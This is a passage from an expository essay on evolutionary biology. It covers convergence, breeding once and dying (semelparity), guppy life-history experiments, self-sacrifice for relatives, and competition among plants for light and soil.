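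The effect was weaker when the numbers in C could also evolve, because this gave the lineages new ways to reach the same trait values. In a related set of simulations, the lineages also adapted less completely when selection acted on many traits, so lineages may not reach a solution even when it is the only one. The model also gives every lineage exactly the same target, whereas natural environments that seem alike may favour different traits.

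### Environments that only look alike

The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are among the best-known cases of convergence in the wild. Similar sets of species have evolved on different islands, with body shapes that match their habitats. Limb length, for instance, correlates with the size of the perches a species uses. Mahler and colleagues (2013) described the convergence as exceptional. Blount and colleagues cite a field experiment in which lizards evolved shorter limbs when they had to use narrow perches. This is evidence that perch size affects limb length, which the correlation alone does not prove. Still, all these lizards belong to one genus, so shared ancestry may explain some of the resemblance.

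Three-spined sticklebacks also live in similar environments in many places, with separate populations in lakes and in the streams nearby. Tobler and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Stuart and colleagues, who found that some pairs of lake and stream populations had evolved much more similarly than others. The variation was related to differences in habitat structure, food and parasites, which the labels "lake" and "stream" leave out. Some of what looks like contingency may therefore be a predictable response to such differences.

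Turner, Marshall and Cooper (2018), in *Parallel genetic adaptation across environments differing in mode of growth*, tested this more directly by building environments that shared one feature but not another. They let 30 populations of the bacterium *Burkholderia cenocepacia* evolve for 90 days, or about 600 generations. Some had plenty of sugar, their only carbon source, and others had about a thirtieth as much. Each day, the researchers transferred either a drop of liquid, which favoured free-floating cells, or a plastic bead, which favoured cells that stick to surfaces and to each other in a layer called a biofilm. Each of the four combinations had six populations, and six more grew on smaller beads to check the effects of population size.

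To measure genetic similarity, Turner and colleagues compared how common mutations in each gene had become in two populations. If a and b are the frequencies for one gene in the two populations, the similarity is

1 − Σ|a − b| / Σ(a + b)

with both sums taken over all genes. The result is 0 if the populations have no mutated genes in common and 1 if the same genes have mutations at the same frequencies. Suppose one population has a mutation in gene A in all its cells and in gene B in half of them, while another has mutations in genes A and C, each in half its cells. The differences add up to 1.5 and the frequencies to 2.5, so the similarity is 0.4.

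Populations from the same environment had an average similarity of 0.373, compared with 0.129 for populations from different environments. Environments that shared either the sugar level or the mode of growth also generally produced more similar populations than environments that shared neither. The two low-sugar environments were an exception. The similarity between them was only 0.018, and no gene mutated repeatedly in both.

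Turner and colleagues suggest that the reason is a trade-off. The substances that hold a biofilm together contain a lot of carbon, so when carbon is scarce, a cell that makes more of them has less left for growth. Scarcity may therefore have favoured different changes in cells on beads and cells in liquid. Consistent with this, populations from the low-sugar bead environment grew worse in liquid than their ancestor did. However, the low-sugar pair no longer stood out when the researchers used a different measure of genetic distance. Still, the experiment shows that two environments can share what would ordinarily be called the same pressure and still favour different changes.

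The experiment also shows that an environment can contain a selection pressure nobody intended. Many of the high-sugar populations acquired mutations affecting a protein that stores iron. The researchers had added no iron to the liquid, and they think that bacteria with plenty of sugar probably ran short of it. All 15 populations with mutations associated with this protein's gene had one at the same position in the DNA.

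Tobler and colleagues found that the details of the environment also matter among much more distant relatives. They studied ten lineages of fish, spanning 40 million years of divergence, that had independently moved into springs containing hydrogen sulphide, a poison that interferes with how cells use oxygen. For each of the 45 pairs of lineages, they counted how many of 11,390 genes had shifted their activity in the gills of both, relative to fish from ordinary water. The count ranged from 0 to 412. Several genes that help break down sulphide shifted in most pairs, but other changes were much less consistent.

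To explain the range, Tobler and colleagues compared the springs on 24 measures of water quality and climate. Fish from more similar springs shared more changes. The estimated effect of environmental distance, in the standardised units of their model, was −0.34 (95 per cent interval −0.51 to −0.17). The estimate for distance in ancestry was 0.13 (−0.22 to 0.44), so there was no evidence that close relatives converged more, although a modest effect remains possible. Three species that live in the same spring, each from a different genus, were highly convergent in gene activity.

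These results are correlations from only ten lineages, and unmeasured features of the springs could be responsible. Tobler and colleagues also give a good reason why ancestry might matter less here than elsewhere. Sulphide disrupts cellular machinery that nearly all animals share, and adaptation mostly involved adjusting an ancient system for breaking sulphide down, so even distant relatives started with much the same biochemistry.

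### Close and distant relatives

Terry Ord and Thomas Summers studied the effect of ancestry across many kinds of animals in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*. They searched the literature from 2003 to 2012, selected 96 of 2,602 articles as being on repeated adaptation in animals, and added some cases from other sources. They then grouped the reports by how long ago the lineages had separated, in intervals of 20 million years, and counted the reports in each group.

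The number of reports of repeated evolution fell sharply as the species compared became more distantly related. If ancestry made no difference, the number should generally have risen, because any large family tree contains many more pairs of distant relatives than of close ones. Among mammals whose common ancestor lived within the last 10 million years, repeated evolution of anatomical traits was almost 80 times as common as expected from the number of pairs alone. Reports for behaviour and physiology were spread more evenly between close and distant relatives, as were reports of animals solving a problem in different ways, such as fish whose jaws differ in shape but perform equally well on the same food.

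The figures may partly reflect what biologists choose to study. Most specialise in one group of animals, so they may overlook resemblances between distant relatives. Ord and Summers reply that such a bias should affect every kind of trait, yet behaviour and anatomy gave different results. This only partly answers the objection. They acknowledge that researchers who study anatomy may require a closer resemblance or compare closer relatives. If the difference is real, behaviour can converge across lineages whose bodies have little in common. Unrelated animals would then be somewhat more informative about self-preservation, much of which is behaviour.

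Counting reported cases of convergence also leaves out the cases where it did not happen. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times in the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced similar conditions and did not evolve them. Blount and colleagues call this the problem of the denominator, and point out that it is just as easy to list animals and plants with no counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons and kiwis. They suggest New Zealand as a test of the idea that life on other planets would resemble life here. Its only native land mammals were bats, and its wildlife came to include flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground.

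### Conditions that make repetition likely

The strongest evidence is that evolution repeats itself when a selection pressure is both strong and truly shared. Orgogozo describes eight yeast populations that evolved for about 200 generations with very little sulphate. Researchers sequenced two clones from each population, and 15 of the 16 had extra copies of *SUL1*, a gene for a protein that takes up sulphate. The remaining clone had other changes in the same gene. No such mutations appeared in yeast with normal sulphate, so the shortage was clearly responsible. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) discusses an even more uniform case, in which 20 patients with HIV received a single drug. In 19 of them, resistance took over within three months through the same mutation.

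Chance still plays a role under strong selection. A small population may wait a long time for the right mutation, which makes the timing hard to predict. Outside the laboratory, it is also often hard to tell whether species share a selection pressure. White animals in snowy places seem to have been selected for camouflage, but the snow flea, a tiny relative of insects that lives on snow, is dark. Orgogozo suggests that it may benefit from absorbing sunlight and have no predators to hide from.

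Evolution should also be more likely to repeat itself where few solutions work. The simulations of gene regulation support this in principle, and the sulphide springs are consistent with it. But in most natural cases, biologists infer the number of solutions from how often lineages evolve the same one, which Blount and colleagues recognise as potentially circular. Experiments on *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that can evolve wrinkled colonies with better access to oxygen, show how this inference can mislead. Its populations usually evolved these colonies by one of three genetic routes, as Wortel and colleagues describe. When researchers blocked all three, they discovered 13 more. The new routes led to similar fitness but required much rarer mutations, which is why the first three had looked like the only solutions.

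It is less clear whether complex environments make outcomes more or less repeatable. Blount and colleagues expect several resources, or a habitat with distinct parts, to give lineages more opportunities to diverge. But Wortel and colleagues cite an *E. coli* experiment in which beneficial variants spread mostly by chance in simple communities and predictably in complex ones.

Evolution is more likely to repeat itself from similar starting points, both in many laboratory experiments and in the literature that Ord and Summers surveyed. Close relatives share genes and ways of developing, but they also tend to live in similar places, so surveys of wild species can't easily separate the effects of ancestry and environment. Laboratory experiments can separate them, and the results suggest that ancestry has a real but variable effect. The *E. coli* strains differed greatly in how readily they evolved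 citrate use under the same weekly routine, whereas the clones on maltose soon reached similar fitness despite their different histories.

The last condition is that outcomes are described coarsely, as discussed earlier, and nearly every experiment that measured more than one level of detail supports it. In one of the largest, which Orgogozo describes, researchers kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. Every population became better at surviving and reproducing in the heat. The researchers found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect two molecular systems. Wild sticklebacks show the same pattern. Of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis, nine had independently lost DNA from the same short region, which controls a gene involved in pelvic development. The breaks in the DNA were in different places each time, and the other four populations had no deletion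 in that region.

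## Self-preservation in living things

The pelvis those sticklebacks lost carries spines that make the fish hard for predators to swallow. Sockeye salmon give up much more. They swim back to the stream where they hatched, spawn and die. Such cases are surprising because self-preservation seems more likely than any other trait to evolve everywhere. An organism that dies before reproducing leaves no offspring, so selection in almost any environment favours variants that live long enough to reproduce.

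All cells repair damage to their DNA, many bacteria cut up the DNA of invading viruses, many plants store poisons in their leaves, and animals hide, flee or fight. Some DNA-repair proteins, however, are so similar in bacteria, plants and animals that these organisms almost certainly inherited them from a common ancestor, so the similarity isn't evidence of convergence. Defensive spines are better evidence, because hedgehogs, echidnas and porcupines evolved theirs separately.

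Selection favours survival only as far as it leads to more descendants, and the energy an organism spends on its own upkeep is not available for offspring. *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), an ecology exercise for students, expresses this trade-off in a formula. If an organism spends a share E of its energy on reproduction, its chance of surviving the year is

P(1 − Eᶻ)

P is the organism's chance of surviving if it does not reproduce, and a higher z means reproduction does less harm to survival. Suppose P is 0.5 and the organism spends half its energy on reproduction. Its chance of survival drops to 0.375 if z is 2, but stays very close to 0.5 if z is 20, so it can then have many offspring and still look after itself. Reproducing less can also be pointless, as in a pond that dries out every summer and kills the adults however little they reproduce.

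### Breeding once and dying

Semelparity means breeding once and then dying. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole noticed that surviving to breed again adds surprisingly little to population growth. Suppose an annual plant produces 11 seeds and dies, while a perennial produces 10 seeds every year and never dies. If every seed survives, each annual leaves 11 plants the following year, and each perennial leaves 10 plus itself, so both populations grow elevenfold every year. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) quotes Cole's conclusion that becoming perennial is "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size". One more seed seems easy to produce, so perennials should be rare, yet repeated breeding is more common in nature.

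Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by dropping the assumption that all the young survive. Course notes from Brown University give the derivation. Let c be a seed's chance of surviving its first year and p an adult's chance of surviving another year. An annual with A seeds leaves cA plants the next year. A perennial with B seeds leaves cB plants and has a chance p of still being there itself. The annual does better if cA is greater than cB + p, which means that

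A − B > p/c

The left side is the number of extra offspring the single breeder produces, and the right side is the average number of young needed to replace one surviving adult. Cole had in effect set both p and c to 1.

Suppose 80% of adults survive the year but only 10% of the young do (p = 0.8, c = 0.1). An organism that breeds once and dies then needs more than 8 extra offspring to outcompete one that can breed again. A perennial with 10 seeds leaves an average of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 plants, and an annual needs 18 seeds to match it. If instead 10% of adults and half the young survive (p = 0.1, c = 0.5), the threshold is only 0.2 extra offspring, or one more for every five parents, so selection favours breeding once and dying even when this raises fertility only slightly.

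In this condition, only the danger to adults relative to the danger to the young matters. If p is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the single breeder needs 2 extra offspring, and it still needs 2 if a new hazard cuts these chances to 0.2 and 0.1. A harsher environment therefore favours single breeding only if it reduces adults' chances by a larger proportion than those of the young.

The model assumes that the young breed after one year, that crowding has no effect, and that conditions do not vary between good and bad years. Later models relax these assumptions, and their predictions are less clear-cut. If the young do badly in some years, adults that survive to breed again have an advantage, but this depends on the pattern of good and bad years. Young and Augspurger (1991) point out in *Ecology and Evolution of Long-lived Semelparous Plants* that many plants that breed only once live in deserts and other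 places with unpredictable rain, where a single attempt should be especially risky.

Young and Augspurger describe a good test of the basic idea in giant lobelias on Mount Kenya. *Lobelia telekii* grows for years, flowers once and dies, while its relative *L. keniensis* flowers repeatedly. The single flowering of *L. telekii* produces four to five times as many seeds as one flowering of *L. keniensis*. Adult *L. keniensis* survive less often and wait longer between flowerings towards the drier ground where *L. telekii* replaces them. Near the boundary, a second flowering becomes so unlikely that a plant would leave more offspring by putting all its resources into the first. In 1991 this was the only case in which anyone had tested such a model with field data.

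Few animals breed only once in their lives. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of single breeding in about 5,000 of the million named species, or 0.5 per cent. The true figure may be higher. They found only 30 named species of ray-finned fish that breed once, while an earlier estimate of 1 per cent of fish would imply about 2,700.

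Females that breed once mostly fit the Charnov and Schaffer condition. Pacific salmon make a long and exhausting journey upriver, and few would survive to make it twice even if they saved some energy. Salmon-family species that breed once use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves in breeding, and the others use less than 60 per cent. Freshwater relatives with short journeys breed repeatedly. But programmed death evolved only once in female salmon, so the species that breed once count as one independent case. Earwigs provide at least three cases, and in each a tropical lineage moved into temperate and then subalpine areas while its females went from several clutches to two and then to one. The earwig study covered only seven of the family's 65 genera and did not measure how much effort the females put into breeding.

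All male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, die at about 11 and a half months, at the end of a single mating season. They barely eat or sleep, mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and break down their own muscle for fuel. Stress hormones then destroy their immune systems. Castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests and home ranges and can live to breed a second year, so the habitat doesn't make death at this age inevitable.

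Competition between males seems to explain why they survive poorly after mating. In a comparison of 52 species of insect-eating marsupials, males survived less well after mating in species with larger testes and longer copulation, which indicate stronger competition between the sperm of different males. If the last bit of effort wins most of the matings, a male that holds back may leave hardly any offspring. The physical environment still has an indirect effect. Insects are most abundant at one time of year, so the females all breed at about the same time and the males have only one short season to compete in.

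In some species, an individual can either die after breeding once or survive to breed again. Hughes treats single and repeated breeding as the ends of a continuum. Some male chinook salmon raised in hatcheries have recovered after spawning and bred a second and even a third time. Young and Augspurger mention bamboo that normally flowers once and dies but can flower repeatedly after researchers fertilise it. A change in the surroundings can thus prolong an individual's life without further evolution.

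### Guppies and the danger from outside

Most animals breed more than once but don't live as long as they could. Selection changes how early they start to breed and how many resources they put into it, and researchers have watched this happen in guppies. In the mountain streams of Trinidad, guppies below the waterfalls live with large predatory fish. Above the waterfalls, the only other fish is a killifish that sometimes eats guppies. The guppies below the falls mature earlier and put more resources into each litter.

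*Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) reports two experiments in which researchers moved guppies from below a waterfall to a stretch above it that had no guppies. Years later, the team collected fish from both places and bred them in the laboratory for two generations, so that any remaining differences would be inherited. In the Aripo River, after 11 years or about 18 generations, males from the transplanted population matured at 58.2 days on average, compared with 48.6 for males from the original site. Females from the transplanted population produced their first litter about eight days later (the samples totaled 54 males and 51 females). These fish also put a smaller share of their food into reproduction early in life. In the El Cedro River, males had evolved to mature 12 days later within four years, but females had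 not yet changed significantly.

David Reznick's team marked and recaptured guppies in seven populations with predators and seven without, and found that predators raised the death rate about equally for fish of all sizes. This contradicted the obvious explanation for the guppies' evolution, that the predators mainly eat adults. The reasoning, close to Charnov and Schaffer's, was that where adults are likely to die soon, a fish that waits to breed may never do so, and where adults are safe, it can grow first. On the theory Reznick had been using, an equal rise in deaths at all sizes should have produced no evolution. In an interview for Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, Reznick said the finding upset him at first, until he remembered that he had already seen the guppies evolve.

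In a larger experiment, described in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution* (2019), Reznick, Bassar and colleagues moved guppies into four streams without predators in 2008 and 2009 and counted them every month. The males did not evolve later maturity for two to three years, by which time the guppies had become crowded and their food scarcer. If safety alone had driven the change, selection should have been strongest at the start. The two streams that started with more fish per square metre reached peak density a year earlier, and males there evolved later maturity a year earlier too. Crowding therefore seems to be the main cause, which would mean that the absence of predators worked largely by letting the guppies become crowded and short of food. With two streams of each kind, this evidence is only suggestive, and a direct effect of safety may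 also have contributed.

Biologists have had a related dispute about ageing. In 1957 the evolutionary biologist George Williams argued that external causes of death, such as predators and disease, should make a species age faster. If few animals live to be old, selection does little to remove genes that are harmful late in life. In *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies*, Reznick, Bryant and colleagues (2004) describe this as the prediction of the classical theories.

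The objection is that a danger that is the same at every age may not weaken selection for staying healthy in later life. Suppose a new disease halves every animal's chance of surviving each year. An animal is then only a quarter as likely to be alive to breed two years from now. But the population will also be a quarter of the size it would have been, so each offspring born then will make up four times as large a share of it. The two effects cancel, and selection for staying healthy in later life is as strong as before.

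The cancellation may not hold if crowding limits the population. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) explain in *r- and K-Selection Revisited* that a danger spread evenly over all ages should favour earlier breeding if crowding mainly kills the young, but should change nothing if crowding raises the death rate equally at every age. To predict how danger affects the upkeep of the body, we need to know which individuals it kills and what limits the population.

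Guppies do not fit the classical prediction that animals in dangerous surroundings evolve bodies that wear out sooner. *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* reports an experiment on 240 females from two rivers, half of them descended from fish that lived with predators. All of them lived in the laboratory, safe from attack, so the differences in lifespan came from the fish themselves. Those whose ancestors had lived with predators matured earlier but also lived longer. This result from one species does not refute the theory for all animals.

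### Defences that disappear

Defences against predators take energy and time, and a lizard that flees at every disturbance has less time to feed. If the predators are gone, selection should favour individuals that put less into defence. Charles Darwin and other early visitors to remote islands noticed how tame the animals were, but no one tested this across many species until much later.

In 2014, William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland used data on 66 lizard species to compare how close a person could walk to a lizard before it ran. Lizards on islands let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and the distance was shorter on more remote islands. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the lizards' size and the speed of the approach, and kinship between the species explained little of the remaining variation. However, the researchers used distance from the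 mainland as a stand-in for the scarcity of predators, so some other feature of remote islands could be partly responsible.

Natalie Wright, David Steadman and Christopher Witt measured predators more directly in a 2016 study of island birds. Rails, pigeons, ducks and several other groups have independently evolved flightless species on islands. Wright, Steadman and Witt examined 366 populations of birds that can still fly, from the Caribbean and the Pacific, to see whether they are also evolving toward flightlessness. On islands with fewer predatory birds and mammals, the birds had smaller flight muscles and longer legs. The trend held across nine families that differ widely in size, diet and style of flight, which makes it good evidence of convergence.

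Flight muscles use a lot of energy even at rest, so smaller ones save energy. Most of the populations still fly, probably because flight has other uses. A pigeon that travels between fruiting trees needs its wings even if nothing hunts it. A defence is therefore more likely to disappear completely if it serves no other purpose.

The loss can be fatal if predators come back. The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. On the Galápagos Islands, marine iguanas had lived for millions of years with almost no predators before people brought cats and dogs. In a study published in 2007, Thomas Rödl and colleagues chased iguanas that had never met such predators. The animals became warier with experience, but only within a narrow range. They still let a person come so close that they would have needed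 roughly ten times the distance to escape a dog or a cat.

Guppies from safe streams also struggle when moved to dangerous ones. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey simulated populations of 150 guppies, using growth and death rates from real streams. When they moved guppies from a stream without large predators to one with them, 15 of 20 simulated populations died out within three years. Only four of 20 died out when the guppies came from another dangerous stream. The simulations left out the effects of crowding, so they wrongly favoured the fast-breeding guppies from dangerous streams even in safe ones, but crowding matters less in a population that is dying out. According to *Sex‐specific genetic differences in endurance swimming of Trinidadian guppies*, researchers have also tried to move real guppies from safe streams to dangerous ones and have never succeeded.

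So selection in a safe place can remove defences that the animals will later need. It can restore them only if enough individuals survive for long enough, and most of the birds on Guam did not survive that long.

### Dying for relatives

In the cases so far, organisms save on their own protection in order to have more offspring. Some organisms die without having any. Biologists explain most of these deaths by relatedness, the chance that two individuals carry the same gene because they inherited it from a shared ancestor. A gene that leads its carrier to help relatives can spread if

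relatedness × benefit to the relatives > cost to the helper

with benefit and cost both measured in offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published this rule in 1964. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of one half, so giving up two offspring of one's own is worthwhile if it lets a sibling have more than four extra.

Many bacteria have mechanisms that kill the cell when a virus infects it. The virus would usually copy itself and then burst the cell, releasing dozens of new viruses or more, but these mechanisms kill the cell before the copies are ready. The infected cell loses little, since the virus would probably have killed it anyway, and its neighbours escape infection. In a growing colony, most of those neighbours are its clones, with a relatedness close to 1.

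A cell that kills itself when infected helps its genes spread only if the neighbours it protects are relatives. Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi tested this in 2012 with *E. coli* and one of its viruses. Bacteria that killed themselves when infected did well in a habitat where cells stayed near their own kind. They failed where everything mixed freely, because unrelated competitors benefited from the deaths just as much. The suicide mechanism was the same in both habitats, so its success depended on how each habitat distributed the cells.

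A honeybee worker's sting has barbs that catch in the skin of a mammal. When she pulls away, the sting tears out of her abdomen and goes on pumping venom, and she dies. She loses almost no offspring by dying, because workers seldom lay eggs and other workers eat most of those they do lay. Stinging benefits the queen and the future queens and males that she produces. Queens mate with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. With ten equally successful fathers, the average relatedness among workers would be about 0.3, well below the 0.75 of full sisters in bees. Selection can still favor stinging, because the benefit to the worker's relatives is large and she gives up so few offspring.

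The queen's sting has much smaller barbs than a worker's, and she can use it on rival queens without dying. A male bee loses part of his abdomen and dies when he mates. Queens, workers and males live in the same hive and face the same dangers outside it, but they differ in how many offspring would be lost if they died. The loss would be greatest for the queen, and only she has a sting she can use again.

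The geneticist Brian Charlesworth pointed out that self-sacrifice for relatives can evolve only if some carriers of the genes for it do not perform it. A gene that made every young bird carrying it die to save four siblings would disappear, because no carrier would live to breed. This is true even though Hamilton's rule seems to favour the gene, since half of four is more than one. In real cases, some carriers survive. Queens carry the genes for a worker's sting but do not sacrifice themselves, and when an infected bacterium kills itself, its healthy clones live on with the same genes.

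An animal can survive even an exhausting effort to reproduce. The Antarctic sea star *Neosmilaster georgianus* uses up its energy stores while brooding its young for months, then needs two years to recover. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez explain that it can breed again because adults seldom die after brooding. If predators killed most adults during those two years, recovering would seldom lead to another brood. How much an organism does to protect itself thus depends on how likely it is to live long enough to benefit, and on how many offspring it gives up by doing so. It also depends on whether its genes would continue without it. A mother of the Japanese earwig *Anechura harmandi* lets her first brood eat her, and few of the young survive if researchers prevent this.

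## Resource acquisition in living things

Those young earwigs begin life with a large meal beside them, but most organisms have to find their own energy and materials. They differ enormously in how much they gather beyond their immediate needs. A honeybee colony can store many kilograms of honey, while a tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. A beech tree takes decades to build a trunk, but the moss at its foot puts almost nothing into height.

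Much of this variation depends on four features of the environment: whether other organisms can take the resource first, whether it spoils, how reliably something else supplies it, and how hard it is to gather. Biologists have tested the effects of competition and supply in experiments. The evidence on poor habitats and on bacteria that live inside insects comes mainly from comparing species, which may differ in other relevant ways.

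### Why plants grow tall

A stem captures little light and takes energy and material to build and maintain. Plants with tissue that carries water upwards can escape their neighbours' shade by growing taller, but the best height for a plant depends on how tall the others are. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, therefore treat competition for light as a game in the mathematical sense, where each player's best move depends on what the others do.

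Take two plants that share ten units of light. Growing tall costs 3 units. If the plants are the same height, they get 5 units each, and if only one is tall, it gets 9. After subtracting the cost of height, a plant ends up with:

| | Neighbour is short | Neighbour is tall |
|---|---|---|
| Plant is short | 5 | 1 |
| Plant is tall | 6 | 2 |

A plant is one unit better off tall than short, whatever its neighbour does, so selection favours height until both plants are tall. Each then has 2 units, although each would have had 5 if both had stayed short. But if each plant had its own secure 5 units, growing tall would use up 3 of them and bring no extra light, so selection would keep both short.

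Plants also have no reason to compete for height if growing tall uses more than 4 units, because height brings in only 4 extra units here (9 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 1). A partly secure supply can also prevent the contest. Suppose a quarter of each plant's light arrives from a side that the neighbour cannot shade. The plants then compete for only 7.5 units. If a lone tall plant still takes nine-tenths of those, height brings in 3 extra units, exactly the amount that growing tall uses.

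Real plants can grow to more than two heights, so the contest can escalate. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* gives an example in which taller plants repeatedly replace shorter ones, until every plant puts so many resources into height that none can reproduce. If part of each plant's supply is its own, the escalation ends sooner and the remaining population can sustain itself.

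*Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes* reports an experiment in which researchers used nets to hold neighbours away from individual grasses. Without shade from the strongest competitors for light, the weakest gained the most biomass, and their height also fell the most. These plants were adjusting their growth within one lifetime, so the experiment does not show how height evolved. Biologists rely on models and comparisons to study that. Falster and Westoby interpret the layered structure of the world's vegetation, which is inefficient for growth, as the result of arms races over light. Height has other uses, such as spreading seeds further, so competition for light need not explain all of it.

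### Roots in shared soil

Competition for soil is easier to study experimentally, because researchers can decide which plants share a pot. Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, began with a model in which a plant's net gain is

(u/x) H(x) − C(u)

Here u is the amount of root the plant has, x is the total root of all the plants in the soil, H(x) is the amount of nutrients they take up together, and C(u) is the resources the plant puts into its own roots. Each plant gets a share of the nutrients equal to its share of the roots. If a plant has the soil to itself, an extra root helps only by finding nutrients its other roots would miss. In shared soil, the extra root also takes nutrients that a neighbour would have had, so each plant grows more root than would be best for the group. Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, chose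 parameter values that reproduce the original graphs and found that a plant with its own soil does best with about 2.6 units of root. Plants sharing soil in pairs settle at 3.0 units each, and plants sharing in groups of ten settle at 3.4.

Gersani and colleagues tested the model by growing soybeans either alone in a pot or in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients. The sharers produced 85 per cent more root than the plants grown alone, which produced 30 per cent more seed by weight than the sharers, with more pods, more seeds in each pod and slightly larger seeds. Total plant mass did not differ, so the sharers had apparently grown roots at the expense of seeds.

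But each sharer could also spread its roots through twice as much soil, and a plant may grow more root simply because it has more room. Semchenko, Hutchings and John examined this problem with oats in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (2007). Plants did equally well with and without root competition, and substances released by the roots held back root growth in partitioned pots. Semchenko and colleagues suggest that plants with more room may also place their roots inefficiently, which could explain the sharers' lower seed yield.

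Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, grew plants in pairs and gave each plant 4.5 litres of growing medium. Some pairs had a plastic film between them, which blocked everything, and others had a fine mesh that let water and nutrients through but not roots. Soybeans grew the same amount of root and seed with either divider. Sunflowers grew less overall with the mesh, and probably grew less root.

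Cabal objects that the mesh removes most of the competition, because two identical plants use up nutrients at the same rate and so few nutrients move from one side to the other. Chen and colleagues confirmed that water and nutrients could pass through the mesh, but acknowledge that slow movement through the soil may have left the plants only partly sharing them. Their result is good evidence that these soybeans did not grow extra roots merely because a neighbour was present, but weaker evidence about soybeans that fully share water and nutrients.

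Cabal also defends the original experiment, arguing that two plants in a double pot could each grow as much root as a plant with its own pot, so any extra root is wasteful for the pair. This assumes that a plant in a single pot grows the best amount of root, which the oat results give some reason to doubt. Murphy and Dudley, who also studied soybeans, found that plants with root neighbours grew more without putting a smaller share into reproduction.

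Some plants seem to respond to competitors before nutrients run short. According to *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground*, plantains growing among other species had three times the expected root length after four weeks. The nutrient-rich layer of soil still had about as much nitrate as it did where plantains grew only with other plantains.

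The distance between plants may explain some of the conflicting results. Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *The exploitative segregation of plant roots*, added the resources needed to reach distant soil to a model of root competition. The model predicts that a plant with a neighbour will grow more root close to its own stem and less towards the neighbour. Whether it grows more root in total depends on how close the two plants are. The team grew pepper plants singly and in pairs, and injected dyes to tell the roots apart. The paired plants concentrated their roots near their own stems, as the model predicted. But Princeton University's *How plants compete for underground real estate affects climate change* (2020) reports that single and paired plants did not differ in total root mass or number of seeds, so competition had changed where the plants gathered resources but not how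 much they gathered.

Shared soil therefore sometimes leads plants to gather more than is good for them collectively. Chen and colleagues point out that peas, common beans and soybeans have each done this in some experiments but not in others. Extra root may also give a plant less of an advantage than extra height. In the soybean model, a plant with twice as much root as its neighbour gets two-thirds of the nutrients. A slightly taller plant, by contrast, can intercept most of the light before it reaches the plant below.

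### Thrift in poor surroundings

In the 1970s the ecologist Philip Grime classified plants by the hardships of their habitats. He expected habitats with plentiful resources and little destruction of plants to favour fast-growing competitors that quickly capture light and nutrients. Habitats where fire, ploughing or grazing often destroys plants would favour short-lived plants that breed early. Stable habitats that are too dry, dark, cold or infertile for rapid growth would favour stress-tolerant plants, which grow slowly, keep their leaves for a long time and hold on to their nutrients.

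Suppose each leaf contains 10 milligrams of nitrogen, and a plant recovers half of it before the leaf falls. If the leaf lasts a year, the plant needs 5 milligrams of new nitrogen a year. If the leaf lasts five years, it needs only 1. Plants with long-lived leaves grow more slowly, however, because those leaves are usually tougher and less productive. On rich soil, faster-growing neighbours would soon shade such a plant. But on poor soil, a plant may be unable to take up 5 milligrams a year no matter how many roots it grows.

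A long-lived leaf is also worth protecting. Smith (2008) modelled the trade-offs behind these plant types and found that adding herbivores to a stressful habitat favours plants that put more resources into defence and fewer into reproducing and competing.

Ecologists disagree about whether plants compete less on poor soil. Grime thought they did, but David Tilman argued that competition there remains strong and takes place mainly underground, where the winner is the species that can survive on the lowest level of the scarcest nutrient. On this view, thrift helps a plant compete, because a plant that needs very little can draw the soil down to a level at which its rivals starve. Both views predict thrifty plants on poor soil, so finding them there does not settle the dispute. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing species from rich and poor habitats, and these species often differ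 in ancestry as well as habitat.

Simulations can separate some of these factors. In the simulations in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, poor sites supported fewer trees, which reduced competition for light, and the trees evolved wider, less top-heavy crowns.

Bacteria in the nutrient-poor open ocean also use nutrients sparingly. *Prochlorococcus*, which lives by photosynthesis, and *Pelagibacter*, which feeds on dissolved organic matter, make up half or more of the microbes in some surface waters. *Prochlorococcus* can have as few as 1,700 genes and *Pelagibacter* about 1,400, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000. *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities* explains that a cell with less DNA and fewer proteins needs less nitrogen and phosphorus. The two belong to distantly related groups of bacteria, so their small genomes are a case of convergence.

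Small genomes can also result from chance losses, but chance has little effect in populations as large as these. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, therefore conclude that selection almost certainly caused the reduction. Nobody observed the losses, so their conclusion rests on comparison. However, a laboratory experiment shows that selection can remove an unused means of gathering food. All 12 of Lenski's *E. coli* populations lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, which was not in their flasks, and the loss made them about 1 per cent fitter. The loss occurred in every population partly because the DNA involved is unusually prone to deletion.

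### Resources that keep

How much an organism gathers also depends on whether it can store the surplus. Plants cannot store light directly, so they use it to make starch, which they can store. Bees can keep honey through the winter, and squirrels can keep nuts by burying them.

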